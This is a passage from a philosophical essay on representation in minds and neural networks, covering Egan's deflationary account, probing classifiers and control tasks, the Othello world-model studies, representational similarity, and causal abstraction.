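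Egan reads Marr this way. Marr's filter blurs an image and measures how the brightness changes across it, and Egan holds that the mathematical description defines the filter. The same mechanism could be part of a system for hearing, or of an animal in a world where light behaves differently, and it would still compute the same function.

In our world, computing that function helps animals see, because sharp changes in brightness that coincide at several scales usually come from something physical, such as the boundary of an object. Egan counts this fact as part of Marr's theory, so she doesn't reduce the theory to pure mathematics. She excludes only the claim that the filter's output, or some later state, *represents* an edge. She assigns that claim to what she calls an intentional gloss, which theorists add to connect the mathematics with the ability they want to explain.

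Egan also writes that "use is crucial". A reliable cause or a match in structure doesn't give a state its cognitive content unless the system uses the state in a way that helps with a task such as seeing. But she thinks use still leaves several candidate contents, and the theorist chooses between them based on the theorist's own purposes.

Egan illustrates this with a story about a mechanism called Visua, which works out depth from the differences between the two eyes' images. On Earth, some of its states correlate with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the same states of an identical mechanism correlate with shadows, and tracking shadows helps the creatures there to see. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the author writes that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes both edges and shadows. Sales on Earth fall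 because readers need an appendix to learn how people see edges. Egan thinks the new textbook is no less accurate than the old one, only less useful to readers on Earth.

Her view allows for misrepresentation. If the mechanism responds to a shadow in dim light as it would to an edge, we can say that it has misrepresented the shadow. It has computed the same function as always, but we call the result an error because in these conditions it doesn't help the animal see what is there. Egan thinks it is pointless to look for a single right answer to whether the frog's signal represents flies, food or small dark moving things. She has since defended her approach in her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025).

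The two-voltage AND/OR device poses some difficulty for Egan's account of mathematical content. On her account, a device adds if some mapping pairs its states with numbers so that its causal transitions match sums. By that standard, the two-voltage device computes both AND and OR. Egan accepts that mathematical content has a practical side as well, since theorists describe mechanisms with functions they already understand.

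A more basic worry is that a gloss needs someone to write it. The theorist's thoughts about edges must already have content, and if that content were only a gloss too, it would need another theorist. Egan doesn't claim to have explained how thoughts get their content. She argues that a theory of how they do shouldn't start with inner states that have content independently of how anything uses them. That seems right, but it leaves open whether use inside the system could contribute more to content than she allows.

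### Users that are parts

The remaining answer is that use inside the system is enough. In Millikan's theory, the consumers of a representation are inside the animal or its community, and Shea's theory doesn't require an outside observer either. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop Chalmers's idea of implementation in this direction. For a system to implement an algorithm, changing something in the system, letting it run and translating the result into the algorithm's terms should give the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm and running that. They suggest that a state gets its content from its causal role in a working system, which includes both its causes and its effects.

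Searle's own comparison with hearts weakens the reply he would give, that this is only physics and the motor in the paper cutter doesn't read anything. If a heart really pumps blood whether or not anyone is watching, then the motor really responds the same way to low and middle voltages, and differently to high ones, without an observer. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* answers his arguments one by one, including the one about the homunculus, and concludes that they don't threaten the view that machines really contain symbols.

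A nail also responds to the hammer, so response alone can't be enough for representation. One difference is that nothing in the nail stands in for the density of the wood and guides a further process. In the flood-control system from the first section, the byte that opens the valve does stand in for an elevation, though the technician's screen shows it as 130 instead of −126.

| View | What the byte represents | Does the machine have contents of its own? |
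|---|---|---|
| Searle | Whatever a person takes it to represent | No |
| Horsman and colleagues | −126 for the program, if the program really encodes and decodes | Only if some part of it is a computational entity |
| Egan | −126 in the theory, and a depth below sea level in a gloss that explains the valve | Mathematical contents, but none about land apart from the gloss |
| Internal use is enough | 126 metres below sea level, whatever the screen shows | Yes |

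The last view explains the mistake most naturally. The technician has misread the byte, and we can tell because the valve opens when the land is below sea level. On Searle's view, it is hard to call this a misreading without bringing in a second person whose reading takes priority over the technician's.

The byte may need someone outside the system to set up its use, but not to continue using it. An engineer chose a signed comparison and connected the program to the valve, so one could say that the byte has its content only because of the engineer. But the program would still open the valve at the right times if the engineer retired.

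If a machine developed its own codes by learning from feedback, those codes would depend even less on its designers. Engineers might choose the task and the feedback, but nobody would have chosen what each internal state stands for, and the engineers would have to examine the machine to find out.

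## How can we tell what a neural network represents?

Engineers can read every number inside a network that has learned its own codes, but the numbers have no labels, so someone has to work out what a pattern of activity stands for, if anything. How much evidence that takes depends on what we mean by "represents".

### Three standards

Baker and colleagues describe three standards researchers apply. Some researchers call any state that carries information about something a representation of it. Others also require the information to be relevant to the system's goals and in a format the system could use. The most demanding require the system to actually use it.

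Research on the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, shows what evidence each standard requires. To show that the area carries information about faces, neuroscientists only need to find that its activity varies with whether someone is looking at a face. But some electrical sockets look a bit like faces. If they set off the same activity, the disjunction problem arises again, because the area then carries information about faces-or-sockets, and by this standard its response to a socket isn't a mistake.

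To show that the information is in a usable format, researchers train a simple decoder on brain scans to tell faces from other things. They can also assume that the area's job is to find people, which makes its response to a socket an error. But the researchers supply both the decoder and the assumption, and neither shows that the rest of the brain uses this activity. Experiments have found decodable information that has no effect on behaviour.

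Showing that a system uses a structure normally takes an intervention. Electrical stimulation of the brain's face area makes people see something like a face, and damage to it impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities. To support a claim about what the structure represents, the intervention also has to change behaviour in a way that the proposed content would lead us to expect. A stroke might change how a frog catches prey, but not because of anything the stroke represents. Requiring evidence of use also leaves out states that aren't in use yet. Someone may learn a foreign phrase by ear, and it will affect how they respond to speakers only once they know some of the language.

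Baker and colleagues don't rank the standards, since each suits different research. They asked visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference which standard they use in their own thinking and which they use in publications. Nobody reported using a more demanding standard in publications than in their own thinking.

The middle standard always depends on the decoder. Neuroscientists usually say that later visual areas represent object identity in a usable format and the retina doesn't, because they have a simple decoder in mind. But your visual system can recognise objects from your retina's signals, so Baker and colleagues accept that your retina could represent object identity for you but not for an eavesdropper with less computing power.

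### How to train a probe

For artificial networks, the usual decoder is a probe, a small separate model that predicts some property of the input from the network's internal activity. Suppose we want to know whether a language model keeps track of whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. We would go through four steps:

1. Run the model on several thousand sentences, and each time record the activity at one layer as a list of numbers.
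2. Label each sentence "singular" or "plural".
3. Train the probe on most of these pairs, adjusting its weights so that it gives the correct labels high probabilities.
4. Test the probe on the sentences we held back.

The language model itself stays the same throughout.

A good score guarantees that the activity carries information in Shannon's sense. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives the reasoning. Let Z be the label, h the activity, and L the probe's average loss on new sentences, measured in bits as for usable information. Then

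I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − L,

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the activity. If half the sentences have plural subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activity carries at least 0.8 bits about the subject's number. A bad score doesn't show that the information is missing, because a different probe might find it.

On theories that equate representing something with carrying information about it, a successful probe is strong evidence of representation, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes. The paper adds that, on these theories, language models face no special barrier to representing the world.

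### When the probe does the work

The inequality holds for probes of any size, which is a problem if we want to know what the network has computed. The early layers of a language model still contain the words of the sentence in some form, so a large enough probe could learn grammar from its training examples and use it to find the subject. Its success would then reflect the probe's own computation, much as the 256-row table can give the parity of a byte that has no parity bit.

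In 2019 the computer scientists John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks as a check. To test a probe for parts of speech, we make up a second set of labels by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag. "Dog", for example, might get tag 17 wherever it appears. Because the tags are random, the language model can't have learned them, and a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

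Suppose (with invented figures) that a large probe gets 97 per cent of the real tags right and 94 per cent of the random ones. Its selectivity is only 3 points, so its success on the real tags could be mostly memorization. A smaller probe that gets 96 per cent and 70 per cent has a selectivity of 26 points, so its success is better evidence that the network has already partly sorted the words by tag.

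Control tasks detect probes that memorise, but a probe can also compute the property itself. A probe with a built-in parity circuit would do badly on random labels, yet it could find the parity of any byte even if the network had not computed it. One check is to train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Another is to compare the layer with a baseline such as the network's input. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much usable information a layer provides beyond such a baseline.

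### Why probes are usually linear

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the layer's activity for each possible label and turns the sums into probabilities. This kind of predictor could get no information about parity from two coins.

Linear probes became standard partly for convenience, since complicated decoders need a lot of data, which is hard to get from brains. The main scientific reason is that a typical unit in a network starts by computing a weighted sum of the activity in the layer before it. If a linear probe can read a property from a layer, a unit in the next layer could read it in one step. Neuroscientists make a similar assumption about brain areas, and often call information explicit when one plausible step of neural processing could extract it. A linear probe is also less able than a complicated decoder to compute the property itself instead of reading it from the layer.

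Harding describes such probes as proxies for whatever the later layers do. Engineers use them because knowing every weight in those layers doesn't tell them how the layers handle a property such as grammatical number. Harding treats linearity as a reasonable constraint on the probes, but one that evidence about a particular network could overturn.

A linear probe may be too weak a stand-in for the nerve cells that receive a brain area's signals, because a single cell can do more than add up its inputs. It may also be too strong, because a cell usually connects to only a few of the cells in another area, whereas the probe can combine all the activity that the researcher recorded.

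Linear readability describes how information can be accessed, but researchers often describe it as the form of the representation. *Mallory*, a Brains Blog post about language models, distinguishes how many ways a medium can vary from its format, which depends on which variations the operations using the medium respond to. By that definition, a linear probe reveals a network's format only if the network's later layers respond to the same variations as the probe.

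### Finding the board in an Othello network

A small network trained on the board game Othello shows how much a probe's result can depend on the labels. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs of their colour on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer network to predict legal moves in Othello. Its input was only the list of moves so far, such as "F5, D6, C3", and each name was an arbitrary symbol to the network. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, it proposed an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memory can't explain this, because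 the error rate in testing was still only 0.02 per cent when Li and colleagues removed from the training set every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with one extra layer of processing did very well. They concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

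In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) examined the same network but labelled discs "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent, rather than "black" and "white". With these labels, linear probes worked almost perfectly.

| Network | Probe | Labels for the discs | Accuracy at the best layer |
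|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained (Li and colleagues) | Linear | Black, white | 73.3% |
| Untrained (Li and colleagues) | Non-linear | Black, white | 74.6% |
| Trained (Li and colleagues) | Linear | Black, white | 79.6% |
| Trained (Li and colleagues) | Non-linear | Black, white | 98.3% |
| Trained (Nanda and colleagues) | Linear | Black, white | 75.0% |
| Trained (Nanda and colleagues) | Linear | Mine, yours | 99.6% |

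The linear probes for black and white had learned little about colour, even less than their low scores suggest. About 53 per cent of the squares in the test were empty, and empty squares are easy to find because a square stays occupied once somebody has played on it. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 per cent of the time.

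Linear probes fail here for the same reason as in the problem with the two coins. Let T be 1 if black is about to move and 0 if white is, and let M be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and 0 if it doesn't. The disc is black exactly when T and M are equal. No weighted sum of T and M can express this, so a linear probe fails even if it can read both. A non-linear probe can combine them, so the ones Li and colleagues used probably did a small part of the computation themselves, by translating "mine" and "yours" into colours. They didn't do most of it, because the same kind of probe was only 74.6 per cent accurate on the untrained network.

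The network didn't change between 2022 and 2023, so its representation didn't go from non-linear to linear. "Linear" describes a relation between the network's activity and the property that someone chooses to look for. Black and white seem the natural labels to someone watching the game, but the rules are the same for both players, so a network that predicts legal moves only has to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's. Nanda and colleagues call the mistake of looking for black and white "projecting our preconceptions".

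They add the example of a network that calculates gravity and has a unit whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. We could equally call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity. They suggest that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder". For the Othello network, though, we can also ask what the later layers do with the activity.

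### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses its internal activity as a record of the board, Li and colleagues changed that activity in the middle of a calculation. They chose a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activity in small steps until the probe classified the square as holding a black disc. They had to repeat the edit in the following layers because those layers also receive information from before the change. If the network does use the activity as a record, it should now predict the moves that would be legal with a black disc on that square.

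They scored the result by counting errors. If the edited board allowed ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. In 1,000 test cases, the predictions had an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, where no sequence of legal moves could produce the edited board, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

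The impossible boards are the strongest part of this evidence. A sceptic might say that the activity only summarises the list of moves, since the moves determine the board. But no legal list of moves leads to an impossible board, and the network still predicted the moves that the rules would allow on it. (The sceptic could retreat to individual squares, and say that the activity for each one summarises how often its disc has changed hands.)

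Nanda and colleagues got equally good results with a much simpler edit. Their linear probe gives a direction for "mine" on each square, which is a list of numbers. Adding these numbers to the network's activity cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc by adding the direction for "empty", which cut the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

These edits alone don't show whether the network represents colours or ownership. Both methods of editing worked, and when black is about to move, turning a white disc black is the same change to the board as turning "yours" into "mine". Simplicity is a better reason to prefer ownership, since one direction for "mine" works for both players, while a direction for "black" would have to reverse after every move. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network that use only the current player's moves, or only the opponent's,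 and switch between odd and even moves as the turn changes.

A probe can read the board accurately even if some predictions don't depend on the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the legal moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the whole board did. Towards the end most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict them. But when they edited the network's representation of the board in the second half of games, the predictions still changed as expected, and the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, only some of which use the board. If so, we can't give one answer for the whole game to whether the network uses the board.

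Later studies support the main result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes using the labels "mine" and "yours" were 90.8 per cent accurate at the first layer, rising to 99.5 per cent at later layers, and that linear probes work even on a one-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that such models learn the layout of the board.

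### Information, use and error

Harding turns requirements from the philosophy of representation into tests for language models. On this account, a pattern of activity represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

- **Information.** The activity carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activity could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

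Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb. To support this explanation, the researcher would have to find activity in the network that carries information about parts of speech, show that BERT's classification depends on it, and show that it has the value that indicates a verb in this case.

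A successful probe is enough to meet the first criterion. To test the second, Harding proposes reducing the information about the property while leaving everything else alone, and then checking whether the system does its task worse. This is difficult because the information has to shrink for the later layers, not just for one probe, so Harding requires an edit that makes every successful and plausible proxy less certain.

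Leaving everything else alone is also difficult, because the same activity can carry information about many properties. In "The man with the children ___ at us", a model should rate "waves" as more likely than "wave". This may require information both that "man" is singular and that "man", not "children", is the subject. If an edit meant to remove the first piece of information also damages the second, we can't tell from a drop in performance which one the model was using. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports Harding's argument that iterative null space projection, a popular method of removing information, can't separate the proposed property from confounding ones.

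The Othello edits come close to testing the third criterion. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes such a test as inserting information about a property into activity that lacks it, then checking whether the model becomes more likely to mistake the input for one with that property. After an edit, the Othello network proposes moves that are illegal in the actual game but would be legal if one disc had the other colour. We can explain this mistake by saying that the network's activity misrepresents one square.

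Not everyone accepts all three criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about what a model represents less general. It also leaves out the third criterion, misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds that criterion redundant for identifying beliefs. A definition may not need the possibility of error, but it is still useful in practice, because the errors the Othello network makes after an edit are much better evidence of what its activity means than its correct moves are.

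Harding chooses the task in advance and sets aside the question of what connects a model's states to the world beyond its input. The criteria can therefore help us decide which property of a sentence some activity represents, but not what would make that activity about actual waltzes.

Many claims about language models rest mainly on the first criterion. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers points out that probing relies on information more than on use. He explains that the aim is to find states that stand for things, not just any internal activity. The difference between information and use matters for lie detection. Williams and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained probes to tell from a model's activity whether a statement was true. One team called this extracting the model's "internal belief". Ben Levinstein and Daniel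 Herrmann replied that some of these probes failed on new kinds of statement, and that a state counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour in a way that fits its content. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built better sets of statements and used interventions to test whether the activity affected the model's answers.

Even a test of use has to target the right kind of state. Chalmers points out that a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A system that represents a disaster might be predicting it or have it as a goal. A probe for the word "disaster" could succeed in both cases. To tell them apart, we would need to know what the rest of the system does with the state.

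### Do similar models represent the same things?

We can also compare several models rather than probing one at a time. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models grow and improve, they represent things in increasingly similar ways, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. They suggested that this happens because all the models are approximating the same underlying reality.

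To compare two models, researchers give both the same items and measure how similar each model's activity is for every pair of items. One model's activity for a cat might be close to its activity for a dog and far from its activity for a car. Another model's individual activity values may be completely different, but if it also puts the cat near the dog and far from the car, the two models arrange these items alike.

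Landau and Keren accept that such comparisons can show that models organise information in similar ways, but deny that they show what the models represent. Their reason is the disjunction problem. If two models both confuse dimly lit horses with dogs, their arrangements will match on the dimly lit horses too, so the match can't reveal the mistake. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence supports a weaker claim, that models trained on large amounts of data develop similar useful structures. To establish what the models represent, we would have to know what each state does in its system.

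It isn't even clear how similar the models are. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) argue that bigger models have more opportunities to be similar by chance. For example, if two models each assign every item a random pattern of thousands of numbers, nearly all the patterns within each model will be about equally far apart. Both models will then show the same arrangement, although neither has learned anything. According to Landau and Keren, much of the reported similarity disappeared when Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance. The remaining similarity was mostly local, meaning that items that are close neighbours in one model tend to be close neighbours in another. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian view.

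Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trace the disagreement to the measures. They arrange criteria for similarity in a single ordering, called a lattice. The Platonic hypothesis is about agreement at the top of the lattice, but the evidence for it comes from a criterion near the bottom, the overlap between each item's closest neighbours in the two models. After correction for chance, this overlap still grows with model size, but most of the growth in centered kernel alignment, a more global measure, disappears. So whether two models count as having the same representation depends on which relations among their states we compare, as it did for Palmer's lines.

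None of these measures accounts for what happens to the activity afterwards, but a method called stitching does. Baker and colleagues give it as an example of comparing models by use. Researchers feed the activity from an early part of one model into the later layers of another and see how well the combination performs. If it performs nearly as well as the second model did before, the later layers can use the first model's activity. This is better evidence of shared content than a similar arrangement, but it doesn't show what the content is. If two greenhouse controllers could swap counters and still keep their plants alive, their codes would very likely mean the same thing, but we would have to look at the sensors and heaters to learn that the codes stand for seasons.

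## Can any algorithm be found in any network if every operation is allowed?

The Othello edits tested whether a network uses part of its activity as a record of the board. A method called causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a whole algorithm. A researcher proposes an algorithm with intermediate variables, and an alignment map that translates the network's internal states into values of those variables. The network implements the algorithm if interventions on its states have the effects that the algorithm predicts. As Geiger and colleagues write it,

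τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where Lᵢ is the network after an intervention i, H is the algorithm, τ translates states, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. This is like Newell's representation law, with a researcher's interventions in place of changes in the world.

Whether we find an algorithm in a network depends on which maps and interventions we allow. If we allow too many, we may be able to find any algorithm in any network.

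### Two pairs of objects

Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a task that the psychologist David Premack introduced in 1983. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both, and no otherwise. The answer is yes for two diamonds and two smiling faces, and also for a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown. It is no for two diamonds and a smile with a frown. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can do this after some help with symbols, but pigeons haven't managed it.

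The obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. Let the four objects be A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ match, B₂ is 1 if A₃ and A₄ match, and the answer C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ match.

Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that implements this algorithm. In a simplified version, the first layer has four units:

max(0, A₁ − A₂), max(0, A₂ − A₁), max(0, A₃ − A₄), max(0, A₄ − A₃).

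The first two units add up to 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The rest of the network computes |p − q|, where p is this total and q is the total of the other two units. The result is 0 when the answer is yes. The alignment map pairs B₁ with the first two units and B₂ with the last two.

To test the map, we run the network on two inputs and copy part of one run into the other. On the input 0, 0, 1, 0, the network has p = 0 and q = 1, so it answers no. On 0, 1, 1, 1, it has q = 0. If we copy the last two units from the second run into the first, the network computes |0 − 0| = 0, and its answer changes to yes. The algorithm also gives yes, because B₁ is still 1 and B₂ has changed from 0 to 1. Researchers call this kind of copying an interchange intervention, and the network passes every such test.

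### A circuit that skips a step

Geiger and colleagues also describe a second circuit, which gives the same answers in a different way. One of its gates, D₁, checks whether the first pair matches, and another, D₂, computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. The output copies D₂.

| First pair | Second pair | B₁ | B₂ | D₁ | D₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
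| Same | Different | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Different | Same | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Different | Different | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

No single gate in this circuit records whether the second pair matches, but we can work it out from D₁ and D₂, because B₂ is 1 exactly when they are equal. B₁ is the same as D₁, so each combination of D₁ and D₂ corresponds to exactly one combination of B₁ and B₂.

In the algorithm, changing B₁ always reverses the answer, but changing D₁ in the second circuit has no effect because the output depends only on D₂. To imitate setting B₁ to 0, we have to set D₁ to 0 and also replace D₂ with a gate that ignores the first pair and outputs 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ. The second circuit implements the algorithm if we allow replacements like this, but not if we allow only changes to the value of a single gate.

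We can get the same effect by translating. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0. In the table, this corresponds to B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. We change B₁ to 0 and translate back, which gives D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1. The circuit now answers yes, which matches the algorithm, but only because our translation put the new answer into D₂. The comparison of B₁ with B₂ takes place in the alignment map.

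Geiger and colleagues conclude that if something in the second circuit represents that the first two objects are the same, in the sense the algorithm requires, it can't simply be a set of the circuit's states. We have to identify the vehicle by the operation that would make the circuit represent this. On this view, even what counts as a vehicle depends on which operations we allow.

### Maps that mix units

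We can't ban translation, because trained networks seldom keep one variable in one group of units. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the task with two pairs and found no group of units that matched B₁. Rotating a layer's activity was enough to reveal B₁. For example, one unit might hold B₁ + B₂ and another B₁ − B₂. Neither unit holds B₁ alone, but their sum is 2B₁. To change only B₁, we compute the sum and difference of the two units, change the sum, and convert back to the units' values.

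Distributed alignment search finds such a map by training it so that, after each swap, the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. The map's score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the percentage of swaps on new examples after which the two outputs agree.

Most researchers allow only linear maps, which compute weighted sums, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this.

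### Why an unrestricted map always exists

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the method can't rule out any algorithm for the task. They allow the map to be any one-to-one function from a layer's activity to an equal number of new coordinates. The theorem has five conditions:

- **Countable inputs.** We can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with finite strings of text.
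- **No lost information.** Different inputs produce different activity at every layer.
- **Reachable outputs.** For every layer and every possible output, some pattern of activity at that layer leads to that output.
- **Enough room.** The network has separate units for the algorithm's variables, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, and at least one spare unit in each layer.
- **Success.** The network gives the right answer for every input.

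Under these conditions, every algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map on which the network implements it. The theorem covers interventions that set a variable to a value it could have for some input, possibly after other interventions of the same kind.

In the proof, every input produces different activity in a layer, so the activity identifies the input. Anything the algorithm computes from the input is therefore a function of that activity. This lets us choose a map that puts B₁ in one new coordinate and a complete record of the input in the others. If we translate the activity into the new coordinates and back without a swap, nothing changes, and the network still gives the right answer.

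Suppose an input's first pair matches and its second pair doesn't, and we swap in B₁ = 0 from another input. The coordinates now combine B₁ = 0 with the record of an input for which B₁ is 1. No input produces this combination without a swap, so we can translate it back into any unused pattern of activity. The algorithm's answer after the swap is yes, so we pick a pattern that makes the rest of the network output yes. We do this for every possible swap. There are always enough patterns, because there are only countably many cases and a layer of real-valued units has uncountably many patterns. The full proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare units to carry information forward.

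A map built this way is partly a list of the algorithm's answers, and the network's own steps hardly matter to it. Anderson's mimic was more constrained, because it had to copy the original theory's steps.

Geiger and colleagues point out that this is a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's arguments about rocks and walls. Putnam's rock matched only a single run, whereas Sutter and colleagues' maps give the right result even for swaps nobody has tried. Chalmers requires each part of a state to correspond to a separate region of the system. This would exclude the maps, since their new coordinates mix all the units in a layer, but it would also exclude the harmless rotation that revealed B₁.

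### Finding algorithms in untrained networks

The theorem proves that such maps exist, but not that anyone could find one, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train them. They compared a map that leaves the units unchanged, a linear map, and an invertible neural network.

The first test used the task about two pairs, with lists of four numbers as objects and a three-layer network that was right more than 99 per cent of the time. With linear maps, the match with the obvious algorithm was much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which might suggest that the network evaluates the pairs early and has gone on to a later step by the third layer. With the non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect at every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the network evaluates the pairs.

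Sutter and colleagues also applied the maps to untrained networks with random weights. The most complex maps still scored over 80 per cent. Simpler maps scored higher as training went on.

All three kinds of map failed on one algorithm, scoring about 50 per cent. This algorithm copies the first object into a variable and then works out the answer in a single step. The theorem implies that a suitable map exists for the trained network, so the non-linear maps were most likely too small, and further tests supported this. Geiger and colleagues stress how hard it was to find the maps, but that applies only to this algorithm.

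The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical input was "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. In this example the names so far are Juana, Kristi, Kristi, which matches the start of ABBA, so the algorithm outputs the first name, "Juana".

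Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they can't do the task. The map probably solved the task itself. An untrained network still passes on a scrambled record of the words, and a map with several layers can learn to unscramble it, work out the order of the names and change the network's activity so that it produces the right name.

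Sutter and colleagues tracked the scores for the largest model during training. The model began to get the task right at about step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored close to 100 per cent at every stage, including the start. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

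### Which maps should count?

One response is to allow only linear maps, for the same reason that most probes are linear. The Pythia results support this limit, because in a model that couldn't do the task, linear maps were much worse than non-linear maps at finding the algorithm. But Sutter and colleagues report that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may do some of the task themselves.

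Some networks also seem to store information in curved patterns. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* lists many examples, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. A linear map may still be enough for a circle, because it can pick out the plane that contains the circle and swap both coordinates at once. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for research on the inner workings of neural networks, argues that it matters whether features behave linearly, not whether each takes up a single dimension.

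Csordás and colleagues found a harder case in small networks that they trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of the activity encodes the symbol, and its size encodes the position. If the first position has size 1 and the second has size 0.1, the sequence AA gives 1.1 in the direction for A. Both As lie on the same line, so no linear map can separate them, although the network can repeat the sequence. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in an ordinarily trained large language model. But if we allow only linear maps, we can hardly use the results as evidence that networks store information linearly.

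Another option is to allow every map but penalize complexity. But nobody knows how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Researchers had the same argument about probes and, as Sutter and colleagues point out, never settled it. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones helps a little. If an eight-layer map scores 100 per cent both before and after training, its score can't be evidence of anything the network learned. The linear map's score is better evidence because it changes as the network learns. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally.

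Some philosophers would instead first settle what the states represent, then admit only algorithms that respect those contents. Shea's theory could do this for the second circuit. D₁ carries information about the first pair, but it contributes nothing to the circuit's success, so it wouldn't count as a representation of that pair. This seems right, but anyone who wants content to come from the algorithm can't take this approach. On one such view, a state of a child's brain means "those two faces have the same expression" because it has the role of B₂. If the brain implements every algorithm for the task, its states have the roles of all their variables, and so have far too many contents.

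Geiger and colleagues accept the minimal notion of implementation, even with unrestricted maps. With an alignment map, we know exactly how to intervene on a system to get the effects the algorithm predicts, and they don't see what more a causal explanation could offer for one fixed task. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation, because we usually want to know what a system will do with inputs nobody has tried.

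Suppose a child does well with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she follows the obvious algorithm. We should then expect her to do well when one pair consists of arrows pointing up or down, provided she can tell the arrows apart. If she fails, her internal state didn't represent sameness in general. Huang and colleagues tested something similar in language models that judge whether a price lies between two numbers. They used linear maps to locate the variables involved, which helped them predict whether a model would still succeed with an unfamiliar version, such as a price in Turkish lira.

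Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps did badly on this kind of test. Their accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences. They had apparently learned what to do with particular names.

This seems the best of the four responses, because it lets us reject a map on evidence without deciding in advance how networks store information. However, how well a map predicts depends on which new inputs we care about. For example, a map might work for prices in Turkish lira but not for prices written out in words.

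It is also hard to say when a network has made an error. A network might follow the obvious algorithm except that it treats a smile and a smirk as the same. We would like to say that it misrepresents this pair, but a slightly different algorithm with the exception built in fits the network perfectly and implies no mistake. Cummins made the same point with a chess program that might be playing "schess". Geiger and colleagues suggest that we can still prefer the simpler algorithm if it predicts more, or if the larger system treats the answer as an error and tends to correct it. On this view, misrepresentation depends on preferring a simple description to a more accurate one.

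### Do a network's own operations favour its neurons?

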